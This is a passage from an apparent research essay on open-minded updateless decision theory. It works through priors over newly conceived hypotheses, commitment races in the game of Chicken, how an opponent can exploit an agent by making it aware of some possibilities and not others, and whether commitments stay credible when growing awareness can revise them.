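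Sterkenburg and de Heide treat the hybrid's catch-all as a fixed amount of prior probability, but the guarantee still fails because people can tailor new hypotheses to the data. For example, after 20 tosses of a fair coin, somebody might propose that those exact results were inevitable and that the next toss will probably be heads. A fair coin had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing those results, so even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the new hypothesis ends up with a probability of about 99.9%, and the agent adopts its prediction. More tosses will reveal the mistake, but after enough of them, another tailored hypothesis can succeed with an even smaller prior. This can repeat forever, because the agent can give each new hypothesis half of what remains of the catch-all.

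The repair is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. If L is the probability that the agent's successive predictions gave to the past data, and p is the new hypothesis's prior among those now on the list, its current probability is

p × L / (p × L + (1 − p) × L) = p.

The old data cancel out, so a hypothesis can't gain anything by fitting them. This, together with the limit on the total prior available, restores convergence for predictions of the next outcome. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether it also restores convergence for predictions about the whole future.

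With this repair, the two-headed coin still has a probability of 0.1 after ten heads, and an eleventh head raises it to 0.18. That seems too low for such an ordinary hypothesis. Scientists often count old evidence in favor of a new theory. Meacham mentions that Einstein took the long-known motion of Mercury as strong support for general relativity. The repair protects the agent from an endless supply of hypotheses tailored to old evidence, but it ignores good evidence for sensible ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that a real inquiry would normally look for new hypotheses only when the old ones fit badly.

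An updateless agent gains as little from this guarantee as from the convergence of universal priors. It could still require every new hypothesis to take its prior from a fixed total, which would stop it from giving large priors to one new idea after another. But this would also tie the agent to its original estimate of how much it was missing, which may have been far too low by its present standards.

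### Setting the number without looking at the tosses

An agent can check whether the tosses have influenced its prior of 0.1 for a two-headed coin by asking what prior it would have given a two-tailed coin if ten tails had come up. If it would have said 0.001, and it knew of no relevant difference between the two kinds of coin at time 0, the tosses have probably affected its answer. It could also ask someone who hasn't seen the tosses, but it should ask about several kinds of trick coin, because asking only about two-headed coins would hint at the results.

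Macé and colleagues mention a few ways of choosing the number. One, which they call an unrealistic example, is to follow a principle of indifference and give each hypothesis the same probability, as Alice used to do. With two hypotheses, the two-headed coin gets 1/2, and the agent should refuse to pay Omega. If the agent adds a two-tailed coin, each of the three gets 1/3. The principle doesn't refer to the tosses, but the tosses can still affect the result by determining which hypotheses the agent thinks to list.

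Another method is to give more weight to simple hypotheses. "Always heads" is very simple, so this method might even rank it above a fair coin. That makes it a poor method for predicting which coins people carry, though it may be reasonable for the laws of nature. The ranking also depends on the language the agent uses to describe the hypotheses, as it does for universal priors. Macé and colleagues warn that such general principles will often be too hard to compute.

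For coins, a better approach is to ask where they come from. If the agent knew at time 0 that about one coin in a thousand was a trick coin of this kind, it should use 0.001 as its prior and pay Omega. Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice could similarly consider how evolution might have shaped the agents she bargains with. Suppose she gives a prior of 20% to a harsh process that makes 30% of predictors crazy, and 80% to a gentler one that makes 1% crazy. Her prior for a crazy predictor is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%, so she should dare. If she gave the harsh process 40% instead, her prior for a crazy predictor would be 12.6% and she should swerve.

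A causal story like this is the best of these methods when the agent knows something about the relevant causes, because other people can check its assumptions. But Alice still needs a prior, because she has to decide how likely each process was without letting the predictor's move influence her estimate.

### Surprise as a reason to change priors

Sometimes an observation is so surprising that the agent doubts its whole prior. Schipper summarizes a 2012 model by Ortoleva in which an agent has several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each. The agent uses the prior it has most confidence in, and conditionalizes as long as that prior gave the observation at least some minimum probability. Otherwise, it drops this prior, updates its confidence in all the candidates based on the observation, and uses the one it now has most confidence in.

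Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 90% confident in a prior on which all coins are fair, and 10% confident in one on which half of them have two heads. The first prior gives ten heads a probability of about 0.1%, which is below the agent's minimum of 1%, so the agent drops it. The second gives ten heads a probability of about 50%, and the agent's confidence in it rises to about 98%.

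Schipper points out that Ortoleva's agent changes its prior because an event has occurred, whereas an agent whose awareness grows may change it merely because it has had a new idea. The candidate priors also stay the same throughout Ortoleva's model, so the agent must have had two-headed coins in mind from the start. In Schipper's extension, the candidates change as awareness grows. He thinks an agent has more reason to reconsider its prior after an experience or idea that transforms its outlook than after a minor discovery.

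An updateless agent shouldn't choose its new prior in Ortoleva's way, by asking which prior best fits what happened. The ten heads would lead it to a prior of one half for a two-headed coin, and it would refuse to pay Omega. An open-minded agent instead asks which prior would have been reasonable at time 0, and ten heads are hardly evidence about that.

A surprise can still give an updateless agent a good reason to search for hypotheses it has missed. But if it searches only after unpleasant surprises, it will never find the hypotheses that would have made its original commitment look better, so its policy may become too cautious even if it sets each prior fairly.

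## Does open-minded updatelessness collapse into ordinary updating?

If an agent thinks of a new hypothesis after every surprise, it may get a new prior each time. In the comments on the 2023 post by Macé and colleagues, Kokotajlo asked what such an agent still gains by refusing to update. An open-minded agent changes its mind because of what it has thought of rather than what it has seen, but if seeing something nearly always makes it think of something new, it may act as an ordinary agent would. Kokotajlo was also suspicious of the reconstructed prior, which assumes that an agent can remove everything it has learned from observation while keeping everything it has learned by reasoning.

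### A case where the two agents differ

In the earlier game of Chicken, the predictor has dared and Alice has just thought of crazy predictors. If she updates on the predictor's move, she swerves regardless of the prior she gave the crazy type, because swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10.

An open-minded Alice with a revised prior of 5% still dares, because that policy is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1. At 20%, daring is worth −2, so she swerves, as the updating Alice does, but for a different reason. If a crash cost 4 instead of 10, daring would be worth −0.8 at 20%, so the open-minded Alice would dare, while the updating Alice would still swerve.

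So the two rules differ. The updating Alice gets −1 against every predictor, because normal ones foresee that she will give way. Judged by the revised prior p, being open-minded is worth 1 − 10p more than updating if p is below 10%, and no more than updating if p is above 10%.

The 2023 team replied to Kokotajlo that an open-minded agent can do what it would have planned to do had it been fully aware. That is an argument against closed-mindedness and doesn't quite address the worry about updating. Kokotajlo did find it plausible that refusing to update on observations helps somewhat, though he wished he could say exactly why. At least part of the reason is that the normal predictors swerve for an Alice with a 5% prior.

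### How the difference can disappear

All of this depends on Alice's prior that the predictor isn't normal staying at 5% after the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved against a policy of daring, so if Alice had that policy and lets the predictor's move influence her prior, the 5% becomes 100% and she swerves for the same reason as an agent that updates.

Some learning systems deliberately build their new priors this way. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes one that learns which variables in its environment influence which others. When it discovers a new variable, it constructs a new prior from its old posterior, the probabilities it had reached after seeing the data. Suppose it had assigned 90% to one explanation and 10% to another, and it reserves a tenth of the new prior for explanations that include the new variable. The old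 explanations then get 81% and 9%, and the versions with the new variable added get 9% and 1%. This makes sense for a system trying to learn how its environment works. But an updateless agent that did the same would ignore its evidence between discoveries, then update on all of it at the next discovery.

The difference can also disappear without any such mistake, because small priors add up. Suppose Alice gives crazy predictors a prior of 4%. She then thinks of predictors that have bound themselves to dare, and later of predictors that dare as a matter of honor, and gives each 4% as well. None of the three figures is unreasonable, but together they make 12%, so daring is worth −1.2 and she swerves. If she then notices that the second and third types are mostly the same predictors under two descriptions, the total falls to about 8% and she should dare again.

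An agent that is often surprised may go through many such changes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who can repeatedly abandon her beliefs after surprising observations, yet is certain each time that her current beliefs include the truth. If she were updateless, her policy would last only until the next surprise. Kokotajlo granted that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to shift than ordinary beliefs, because the agent has no reason to revise it after an observation that its hypotheses already cover. An agent with many hypotheses could therefore go a long time without changing its prior. He wanted to see in detail how much of the problem this would solve.

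### Arguments and observations

Suppose Alice comes to believe that stubborn predictors win more often and so become more common, and this raises her estimate from 5% to 20%. If she worked this out from what she already knew at time 0, it belongs in her prior and she should swerve. If she inferred it from how predictors have behaved since, it is evidence and she should dare. In practice she may well have done both, since watching a few stubborn predictors is a likely way to come up with the argument.

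In a discussion of Soto's post on updatelessness, one commenter proposed that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay Omega once it had calculated the digit of π that Omega used, but the commenter was willing to accept that. Soto replied that there is no sharp distinction between the two kinds of information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we can't cleanly separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. He added that even if everyone agreed on how to separate them, other agents might still try to gain an advantage by committing before they calculate.

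A further difficulty arises when somebody shows the agent a theorem it had never considered, along with a proof. Seeing the page is an observation, but the agent can check the proof by calculation. One member of the 2023 team said that the agent should ask what credence it would have given the theorem had it been aware of it at the outset, and admitted that nobody knows how to set such priors. He regarded this as a problem for any decision theory that relies on priors over logical claims. That is fair, but open-minded agents will often face the problem, because new ideas often come with reasons to believe them.

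Unlike an observation, a new idea doesn't rule out any possibilities, so an agent can consistently revise its prior in response to new ideas but not observations. This difference remains even if de Canson is right that awareness growth is always a refinement, though having an idea would then be closer to ordinary learning than it first appears.

### Learning which prior is right

Demski's version of open-mindedness goes further than the 2023 proposal by letting observations change the prior too, after a delay. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* justifies this by arguing that an agent has to learn what situation it is in, but that an updateless agent with a broad prior may never act on what it learns because of possibilities like Lizard World.

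He states two conditions that an agent might satisfy. Let P₀ be its original prior, and let Pₜ be what that prior would become if the agent conditionalized on everything it had observed up to time t. Under *eventual learning*,

at time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by P_f(t),

where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent therefore takes every observation into account sooner or later. If f(t) were always 0, it would never update, which the condition forbids.

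Suppose Omega comes every week and the agent's beliefs lag ten weeks behind its observations. If Omega keeps using a toss the agent saw in week 1, the agent pays for ten weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never stops paying, because it never has to act on a toss that is ten weeks old. Once ten weeks have passed, it can also have learned from earlier weeks that Omega keeps its word. Demski wants an agent to learn to pay in this second case. The table shows how the length of the delay affects the result when Omega keeps using the same toss.

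| Delay | Total paid if tails | Total received if heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 weeks | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 52 weeks | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |

With no delay, f(t) equals t and the agent is an ordinary updater, so eventual learning by itself doesn't prevent the collapse. Demski has a slower rate in mind but doesn't specify one. It is hard to see how he could choose one neutrally, because each extra week of delay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss but costs the agent $100 once it has seen tails. The right delay depends on how far the agent trusts its original prior, which is the question the agent was trying to answer.

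Demski's other condition, *learning-UDT*, is stricter. For the original prior P₀ and each updated version Pₙ, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by that prior. No agent can meet this condition when Omega keeps using the same toss, because paying is best by P₀ and refusing is best once the agent has seen tails. The condition therefore requires a prior that limits how much the agent's actions in one possible world can matter in others. Demski imagines a critic who objects that this amounts to advising delusion, since reality might contain such an Omega. He concedes that it might, and leaves open whether a broad prior can meet the condition.

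The critic also objects to eventual learning. Before the toss, the agent would rather pay forever than stop after ten weeks, so it has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it never updates. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* asks why anyone should design agents to update if they will want to stop updating at the first opportunity. Demski answers that an agent with a broad, untested prior might rewrite itself out of ignorance. In 2024 he could add that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves. He and his colleagues have since proved such a theorem, but according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, it assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience. An agent that is still working out which prior to use can't assume it has either. In a later post, *Coherent Care*, Demski defends the appeal of updateless decision theory but says he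 isn't arguing that it is perfect.

### Can an agent tell which updates are safe?

Soto, commenting on Demski's proposal, doubted that any general rule could separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski wants an agent to update on which prior it endorses, but that is itself a fact about the world, and another agent could punish it for updating on that fact. Never updating would avoid this risk, but the agent would then be stuck with its prior forever.

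In his own post, Soto explains why the agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing what to use. If the choice depends on what the agent has learned, the information has already influenced it. Otherwise, the agent made the choice in advance, using its prior, and is being updateless. Alice, for example, can't wait to see whether the predictor dares and then decide whether her policy should respond to daring.

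Demski was willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of update, as long as the resulting theory copes reasonably well when somebody does. He also replied that an agent can get part of the benefit of commitment, without giving up too much, by accepting Omega's offer only some of the time. Soto answered that this doesn't remove the conflict, because in each decision the agent still has to choose between the two. Demski thought their views were compatible, since his was mainly about repeated decisions.

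Soto's argument and Demski's reply seem compatible, because the argument rules out a method that is safe for every prior and in every environment, and the reply doesn't depend on one. But the reply does little to help Alice, who plays only once. She could randomize between daring and swerving, but Demski puts little weight on that option.

Soto and Demski still disagree about how to make progress. Soto would study the priors people actually have and the environment they live in, to see which kinds of learning have turned out to be safe. Demski prefers to prove results under simple assumptions and then make the assumptions more realistic, much as relativity preserved most of the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity. Soto's approach seems more useful for setting the delay in eventual learning, because the right delay depends on what the agent is likely to encounter.

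### When the position remains distinct

Unlike an ordinary updater, an updateless agent will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of outcomes it knows won't happen. For example, an open-minded Alice with a prior of 5% crashes into a crazy predictor for the sake of the normal ones she isn't facing.

To stay like this, she has to be able to set her revised prior without using what she has seen since time 0. That is easiest if she can base it on something like old records of how predictors behave. Most of what she observes must also fall under hypotheses she already has, or the new ones must leave her total probability for dangerous predictors below 10%. She also needs a way to distinguish arguments from observations, and she should choose it before she knows which answer would suit her. If she also adopts Demski's delay, the delay has to be longer than the time between an observation and the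 decision it bears on. An hour would be enough for a game of Chicken but not for a negotiation that lasts years.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet when the agent is uncertain about a coin toss, but harder to meet in a commitment race, where agents can learn a great deal about each other just by thinking. Suppose Alice is open-minded and concludes, by reasoning alone, that the other side will almost certainly never back down. She is supposed to revise her prior to reflect this conclusion, so she gives way, just as an updating agent would. This is why Kokotajlo expects commitment races to continue even among agents that never update on observations.

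## Can others exploit an agent by making it aware of things?

An opponent doesn't have to wait for Alice to think of crazy predictors by herself. It can give her the idea, and in the game where she starts out unaware of them, it only has to dare. Macé and colleagues call the resulting weakness *awareness growth-exploitability*. An agent has it if, for some prior and some type of adversary, its way of choosing policies leads to both of these results:

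1. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that adversary, the policy the agent now considers best has a strictly lower expected utility than the policy it considered best before, with both judged by its new prior.

### How a normal predictor profits from daring

Suppose Alice would give crazy predictors a prior of 15% if she thought of them.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
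|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever happens | 0 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, give them a prior of 15% and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. If she had been certain to dare, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Both conditions hold, so she is exploitable.

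If Alice would set the prior at 5%, a normal predictor would foresee that she'd keep daring, and it would swerve. She is therefore exploitable in this game only if she would set the prior above 10%. To exploit her, the predictor has to know how she would judge an idea she has never had. The predictor in the example never makes mistakes, but a real opponent would risk getting this wrong and crashing.

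Alice can't tell whether a predictor that dares is exploiting her. Both types dare against someone who is going to swerve, so by her prior there is an 85% chance that she is giving way to a normal predictor. She accepts this because there is a 15% chance that the predictor is the other type.

### Why the two aims conflict

When Alice switches from daring to swerving, she gains 9 against a crazy predictor and loses 1 against a normal one. If p is her prior for the crazy type, the switch changes the value of her policy by

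9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

Ex-ante optimality requires her to switch whenever this is positive, which is when p is above 10%. Unexploitability rules out switching because she would lose 1 to normal predictors, however rare they are. So no policy satisfies both requirements when p is above 10%. Macé and colleagues expect the same conflict whenever an adversary can change the agent's mind in the adversary's favor by pointing something out, if the change hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this but is still best across all worlds taken together.

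They define a second kind of open-mindedness for agents that want to avoid exploitation. An agent with *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*, or UE-OMU, follows EA-OMU unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, an Alice with UE-OMU keeps daring, as she would if she were closed-minded. But if she learned that a bridge on her route home had closed, she could still take another road, as long as no adversary could profit from telling her about the closure.

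Macé and colleagues reject UE-OMU because they think it gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. It can leave an agent with no acceptable policy except one the agent considers inferior. This could easily happen in practice, since anyone who meets a crazy predictor will become aware of the type. With a prior of 15%, UE-OMU lowers Alice's expected payoff by only 0.5, but with a prior of 99% she would expect −9.9 instead of −1, just to avoid losing 1 to the remaining 1% of predictors.

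That seems a good reason to reject UE-OMU. Another problem is that the definition of exploitability doesn't require the adversary to be at all likely. For almost any revision, an agent with enough imagination could think of an adversary that would profit from it, so the agent would end up closed-minded about nearly everything. Still, the argument for EA-OMU depends on the agent having good reason to endorse its new prior, and an adversary may be able to influence that prior.

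### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo objected in the comments that commitment races would continue among open-minded agents. An opponent that knows Alice is open-minded can threaten her. She won't update on the threat, but she will become aware of a kind of opponent she hadn't considered, revise her prior and give in. Opponents would also have a reason to commit to strange strategies, because a strategy nobody has foreseen can change other agents' priors.

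Another commenter noted that a "crazy" predictor may be a normal one that committed first. This makes the problem worse. A single predictor that binds itself to dare risks crashing into an Alice who still dares. But if Alice has reason to expect many predictors to bind themselves, a sensible prior for such predictors may exceed 10%, and she then gives way to all of them.

Kokotajlo asked why this was less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, where someone who gives in to threats receives more of them. The 2023 team replied that a fully aware Alice with the same prior would have faced the same loss. They added that if an agent revises its prior only when its awareness grows, others have an incentive to tell it only what it would have wanted to know from the start.

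This is a good answer if Alice ends up aware of everything that matters. But an opponent can choose which possibilities to mention and how to describe them.

### Mentioning one possibility and hiding another

In this illustration, Alice at first knows only of normal human drivers and gives them a weight of 85. Somebody truthfully tells her that there are crazy drivers too, and she gives them a weight of 15. Daring is now worth −1.5, so she swerves. Nobody mentions self-driving cars, which are also normal predictors and all predict her policy and swerve if she is going to dare. If she had thought of them, she would have given them a weight of 150, and the share of crazy predictors would have been 15/(85 + 15 + 150), or 6%.

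| What Alice is aware of | Her prior for crazy predictors | What she does if the other driver dares | Value of her policy by the fullest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | none | dares | −0.6 |
| Normal and crazy drivers | 15% | swerves | −1 |
| Normal drivers, crazy drivers and self-driving cars | 6% | dares | −0.6 |

Alice would have wanted to know about the crazy drivers if she could also have known about the cars, but hearing only about the drivers makes her worse off than hearing nothing. A predictor that wants her to swerve has a reason to mention the drivers and keep quiet about the cars. The problem doesn't come from her priors, since the ratio of 85 to 15 stays the same when the cars are added, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

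The 2023 team's reply fails in this case because they compare Alice with a fully aware version of herself, while her opponent has left her only partly aware. She does have one advantage over an agent that fixes its policy for good after its first revision, because she can go back to daring if she thinks of the cars before she has swerved.

### Splitting one possibility into several

An opponent can influence an Alice who relies on the principle of indifference, even if the opponent has nothing to hide. For example, suppose she has listed 19 types of normal predictor and gives every type on her list the same prior. The opponent then names some crazy types, such as predictors that dare out of honor, out of spite, or because they have locked their steering.

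| Crazy types named | Prior for a crazy predictor | Value of daring | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 = 5% | −0.5 | dare |
| 2 | 2/21 ≈ 9.5% | −0.95 | dare |
| 3 | 3/22 ≈ 14% | −1.36 | swerve |

When the opponent names a third crazy type, her policy changes, although nobody has told her anything about how often predictors dare. She could divide the normal types more finely, but she would need 28 of them to bring the combined probability of the three crazy types below 10%, and the opponent could then name a fourth.

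The proposal by Macé and colleagues doesn't depend on indifference, so this doesn't refute it. But people can make a similar mistake without following the principle, as the participants in the marble experiments seem to have done when a new color appeared. It also doesn't help that Alice would have wanted to hear about all three types. She endorses the 14%, but the figure is 14% rather than 5% because of how many names her opponent chose to give her.

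Alice is safer if she first estimates how often predictors dare regardless of her policy, and only then divides that probability among their possible reasons. If she estimates 5% from old records, three reasons get an average of about 1.7% each and she goes on daring. She should raise the total for a new reason only if it shows that her original estimate left out some predictors.

### What sellers tell buyers

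Economists have studied similar problems in trade. When a seller can prove a product's quality and the buyer knows which qualities are possible, the seller usually can't gain by staying silent. The seller of the best product will prove its quality. A buyer who sees no proof can then rule out the best quality, so the seller of the second-best product also has a reason to prove its quality, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this *unraveling*.

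Heifetz and colleagues show in their paper on prudent rationalizability that unraveling can fail if the buyer is unaware of one dimension of quality. In their example, a product's basic quality is low or high, and it may also have a second feature that makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality one worse. The buyer has never thought of this feature and assumes that the product is the standard kind. With invented numbers, a fully informed buyer would order these quantities:

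| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 2 | 1 |
| High quality | 3 | 4 |

The seller of a high-quality product with the feature tells the buyer about it and sells 4 units instead of 3. The seller of a low-quality product with the feature doesn't mention it and sells 2 units instead of 1. The buyer isn't suspicious of the silence because she doesn't know there was anything to mention. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a buyer who has never heard of a product's rating system. Li and Schipper (2017) designed an experiment to compare buyers who know about both dimensions with buyers who know about only one, and Heifetz and colleagues report that the results gave the theory some support.

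Alice is also in a weak position because she can only dare or swerve. Unraveling relies on a buyer who responds to every small change in her beliefs. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies cases where people can choose among only a few actions. In these cases, a sender may be able to withhold information even if everyone is fully aware. An opponent that has pushed Alice's prior above 10% has nothing to gain from telling her more.

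Contractors have a similar incentive to be selective. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who offers a set of contracts to a contractor without knowing his costs. Some levels of cost have never occurred to her. If she is unaware only of high costs, every high-cost contractor will tell her about them, because otherwise she won't offer a contract he can accept. When there are three cost levels, contractors with the two lower ones also want her to know about the highest, because it makes them look better and they earn more. With more than three levels, her knowing can hurt some of them, because she may focus on expensive contractors and stop offering a contract that suits them. But if she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor will tell her about them, even if his own costs are low.

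Alice's opponents have much the same incentives. She is more likely to swerve if she thinks crazy predictors are common, which benefits any predictor, so none of them benefits from telling her about a large class of normal ones.

### Asking why someone raised a possibility

A listener can sometimes learn from somebody's choice to mention something. Ozbay's *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (2007) introduced a game about this, and Heifetz and colleagues analyze a variant. An announcer knows how likely each of three states is. A decision maker is aware only of state 1, but the announcer can tell her about the others before she chooses an action. Both then receive the same payoff.

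| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| State 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the announcer says nothing, the decision maker chooses left. If he mentions only state 2, she can infer that state 2 is either certain or as likely as state 1. Had he known that state 1 was certain, he would have said nothing to make sure she chose left, rather than risk confusing her. Middle is her best choice in both of the remaining cases.

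This kind of reasoning works well when the two people want the same thing. It helps Alice much less, because a crazy predictor dares no matter what she does, and a normal one dares because it expects her to give way.

Partial awareness can harm people even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In standard models, extra information never makes a single decision maker worse off in expectation. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that it can when the decision maker is unaware of something, even if he understands his options and has a correct prior about everything he is aware of. What he is aware of depends on the state of the world, so his awareness carries information, which he misinterprets. For example, he may draw a conclusion from having become aware of something but can't draw one from having remained unaware of it. Galanis (2016), in *The Value of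 Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness*, finds that the same misunderstanding can destroy opportunities to share risks. An incomplete list of possibilities can therefore harm Alice even if it came from a friend.

### Which defences would help?

Alice could ignore who raised a hypothesis. Her open-minded prior should already leave the source out, because the source is evidence about the hypothesis. Ignoring the source stops an opponent from gaining credibility by sounding sure of itself, but it doesn't protect her from selective disclosure. She gives crazy drivers a weight of 15 whoever mentions them, and she is misled because nobody has mentioned the cars.

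She could instead let her policy depend on the source. For example, she might dare if she got the idea of crazy predictors from the predictor's own move, and swerve if she got it elsewhere. Normal predictors could then no longer profit from giving her the idea by daring. But crazy predictors also give her the idea by daring, so she would crash into them, as she would under UE-OMU. Such a rule can help only if the source is evidence about the opponent that a normal predictor can't easily fake.

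Searching for rival hypotheses is more promising. In the example with the cars, let w be the weight of the normal predictors that Alice hasn't thought of. Daring is the better policy again if

15/(100 + w) < 1/10, which means w > 50.

So she would have to be missing normal predictors with at least half the weight of everything on her list. Francetich and Schipper's contractors suggest that her opponents will be silent about possibilities that would encourage her to dare, so she knows to look for those. If she can't find any in time, she can still allow for them in a catch-all. This corrects for a bias in how she came by her list, without counting the opponent's remark as evidence about the opponent.

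She should also look for crazy predictors she has missed, because searching only for reasons to dare will bias her list in the other direction. A thorough search takes time, which she doesn't have when another car is coming towards her, so it would be better to do most of the searching before she meets an opponent.

Alice could also seek out informants whose interests differ from her opponent's. In an election, for instance, a candidate has a reason to raise issues that a rival would rather avoid. Heifetz and colleagues mention work by Schipper and Woo on how this competition affects how much voters find out. But competition among predictors wouldn't help Alice, because they all want her to swerve, so she would need to hear about the cars from somebody else.

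Francetich and Schipper describe two arrangements that reward or collect this kind of disclosure. In Piermont's, a decision maker gives an expert incentives to reveal new aspects of a problem and can offer a new contract after each revelation. In Pram and Schipper's, a mediator gathers the possibilities that participants reveal and shares them with everyone. Participants can then revise their reports, and this continues until nobody wants to add anything. Both arrangements need someone to set the rules before the parties commit, which is hard in a commitment race.

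## Are commitments credible if growing awareness can revise them?

A commitment influences other people only if they expect its maker to keep it. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window gains nothing if the other driver isn't looking or suspects that she has a spare. Alice's resolve to dare is harder to observe than a discarded steering wheel. If she is open-minded, her resolve also has exceptions that she can't state, because they depend on hypotheses she hasn't thought of yet.

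### What a counterpart can foresee

Macé and colleagues imagine a fully aware predictor. An open-minded Alice who would give crazy predictors a prior of 5% is as credible to this predictor as a closed-minded one.

A less capable counterpart has to guess which ideas will occur to her, what priors she will give them, and whether those priors will change her policy. As an illustration, suppose it thinks that she would back down with probability r if it dared. Suppose also that its payoffs mirror hers, so that it gets 0 if it dares and she swerves, −10 in a crash and −1 if it gives way. Then

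value of daring = −10(1 − r), and value of swerving = −1,

so it dares only if r is above 90%. Others can have considerable doubts about Alice's firmness before those doubts cost her anything. If a crash cost the counterpart only 2, however, it would dare whenever r was above 50%.

The counterpart can estimate r without knowing which hypotheses Alice will come across. Economists have modelled a central banker who, in each period, has a fixed probability of being replaced by a successor who breaks the earlier promises. The public can't tell when this will happen, but it can allow for the risk. The counterpart could similarly count how often new ideas have made Alice back out of past commitments, though her record on small matters may be a poor guide to large ones.

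Doubts about Alice's firmness can also be self-fulfilling. Under Macé and colleagues' definition, a predictor counts as crazy if it dares because it wrongly expects Alice to swerve. Suppose 2% of drivers dare no matter what, and a tenth of the other 98% wrongly expect her to swerve. Then 11.8% of drivers dare even when Alice always dares, so always daring is worth −1.18 and she does better to swerve. An agent that others find hard to predict can therefore lose the benefit of commitment even if no new idea would have changed its mind.

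How much a revision harms an agent also depends on what others are trying to predict. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first shows the agent some practice tosses. Depending on the final toss, Omega either asks the agent for $10 or pays it $100 if it would have handed over the $10. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of being asked is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair. Similarly, Alice can judge each discovery separately if others predict what she will do after that discovery. If they predict her average behavior instead, backing down after one discovery weakens her commitments in the other cases.

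### Does the power to revoke give up value?

A commenter on the 2023 post objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is almost certain that she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. But if she can revoke that commitment and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will give way and end up worse off than if her opponent had known she was bound.

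Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the post, replied that Alice should measure value by her revised prior, and that by this standard she gives up nothing. The commenter also argued that Alice can't expect to become more worried about crazy opponents, because a rational agent's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Clifton answered that this rule doesn't apply to Alice, since at the start she isn't aware of crazy opponents and has no expectations about them.

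When the commenter said that Alice was giving crazy opponents too much weight, Clifton asked what "too much" meant. The commenter meant too much relative to the actual distribution of opponents, which determines how well Alice will do. Clifton's standard was Alice's own beliefs, which determine what she should choose. The following illustration compares an open-minded Alice with a firm one who never revises her policy of daring.

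| Revised prior for always-daring predictors | Their true frequency | Average payoff if open-minded | Average payoff if firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5% | 30% | −3 | −3 |
| 15% | 2% | −1 | −0.2 |
| 15% | 30% | −1 | −3 |

Openness makes a difference only when the revised prior is above 1/10. It then helps her if the true frequency is also above 1/10, even if the prior is inaccurate. In the last row, the prior is only half the true frequency, yet openness leaves her 2 better off per game. She does worse by 0.8 with openness in the third row, where the prior is inflated.

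Suppose a new idea has pushed Alice's prior above 10%, and let a be the chance that the true frequency is 30% rather than 2%. Openness is worth −1 and firmness is worth −3a − 0.2(1 − a), so openness is better if a is above 2/7, or about 29%. Even an agent whose alarms are false two times out of three should stay open-minded in this game. The commenter's objection is right about agents so easily alarmed that more than about 71% of their alarms are false.

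### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

Before meeting anyone, Alice might decide that she would do better to be firm, and fix her current policy permanently. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: the computation needed to think about new hypotheses, the risk of coming to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, and the way others respond to an open mind. None of these has to be decisive. For example, thinking about new hypotheses may still be worthwhile if it takes only a little computation.

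A perfect predictor responds to what Alice will do, not how she decides, so her open-mindedness can make others wary of her only when they have to guess what she will do. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem about agents that choose a whole policy at once. They find even that result unsatisfying, because such an agent leaves its later self nothing to decide and so never has to trust it.

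They therefore also study an agent that makes each decision only when it comes up. Such an agent may want to bind itself just to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although pressing green both times would earn it more.

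To prove that this agent won't prefer to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it faces no such traps. They also assume that it knows the rule its later self will follow but not the resulting decision, and that it values that decision at least as highly as the best option available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it.

Alice doesn't meet the last requirement, because her later self will follow the same rule but with a prior she can't yet formulate. Her present prior includes only normal predictors, so by that prior a later decision to swerve when the predictor dares looks like a loss of 1. Whether she should trust her later self depends on how good she expects its prior to be, so the most important of the three reasons is the risk that she will come to hold beliefs she doesn't now endorse.

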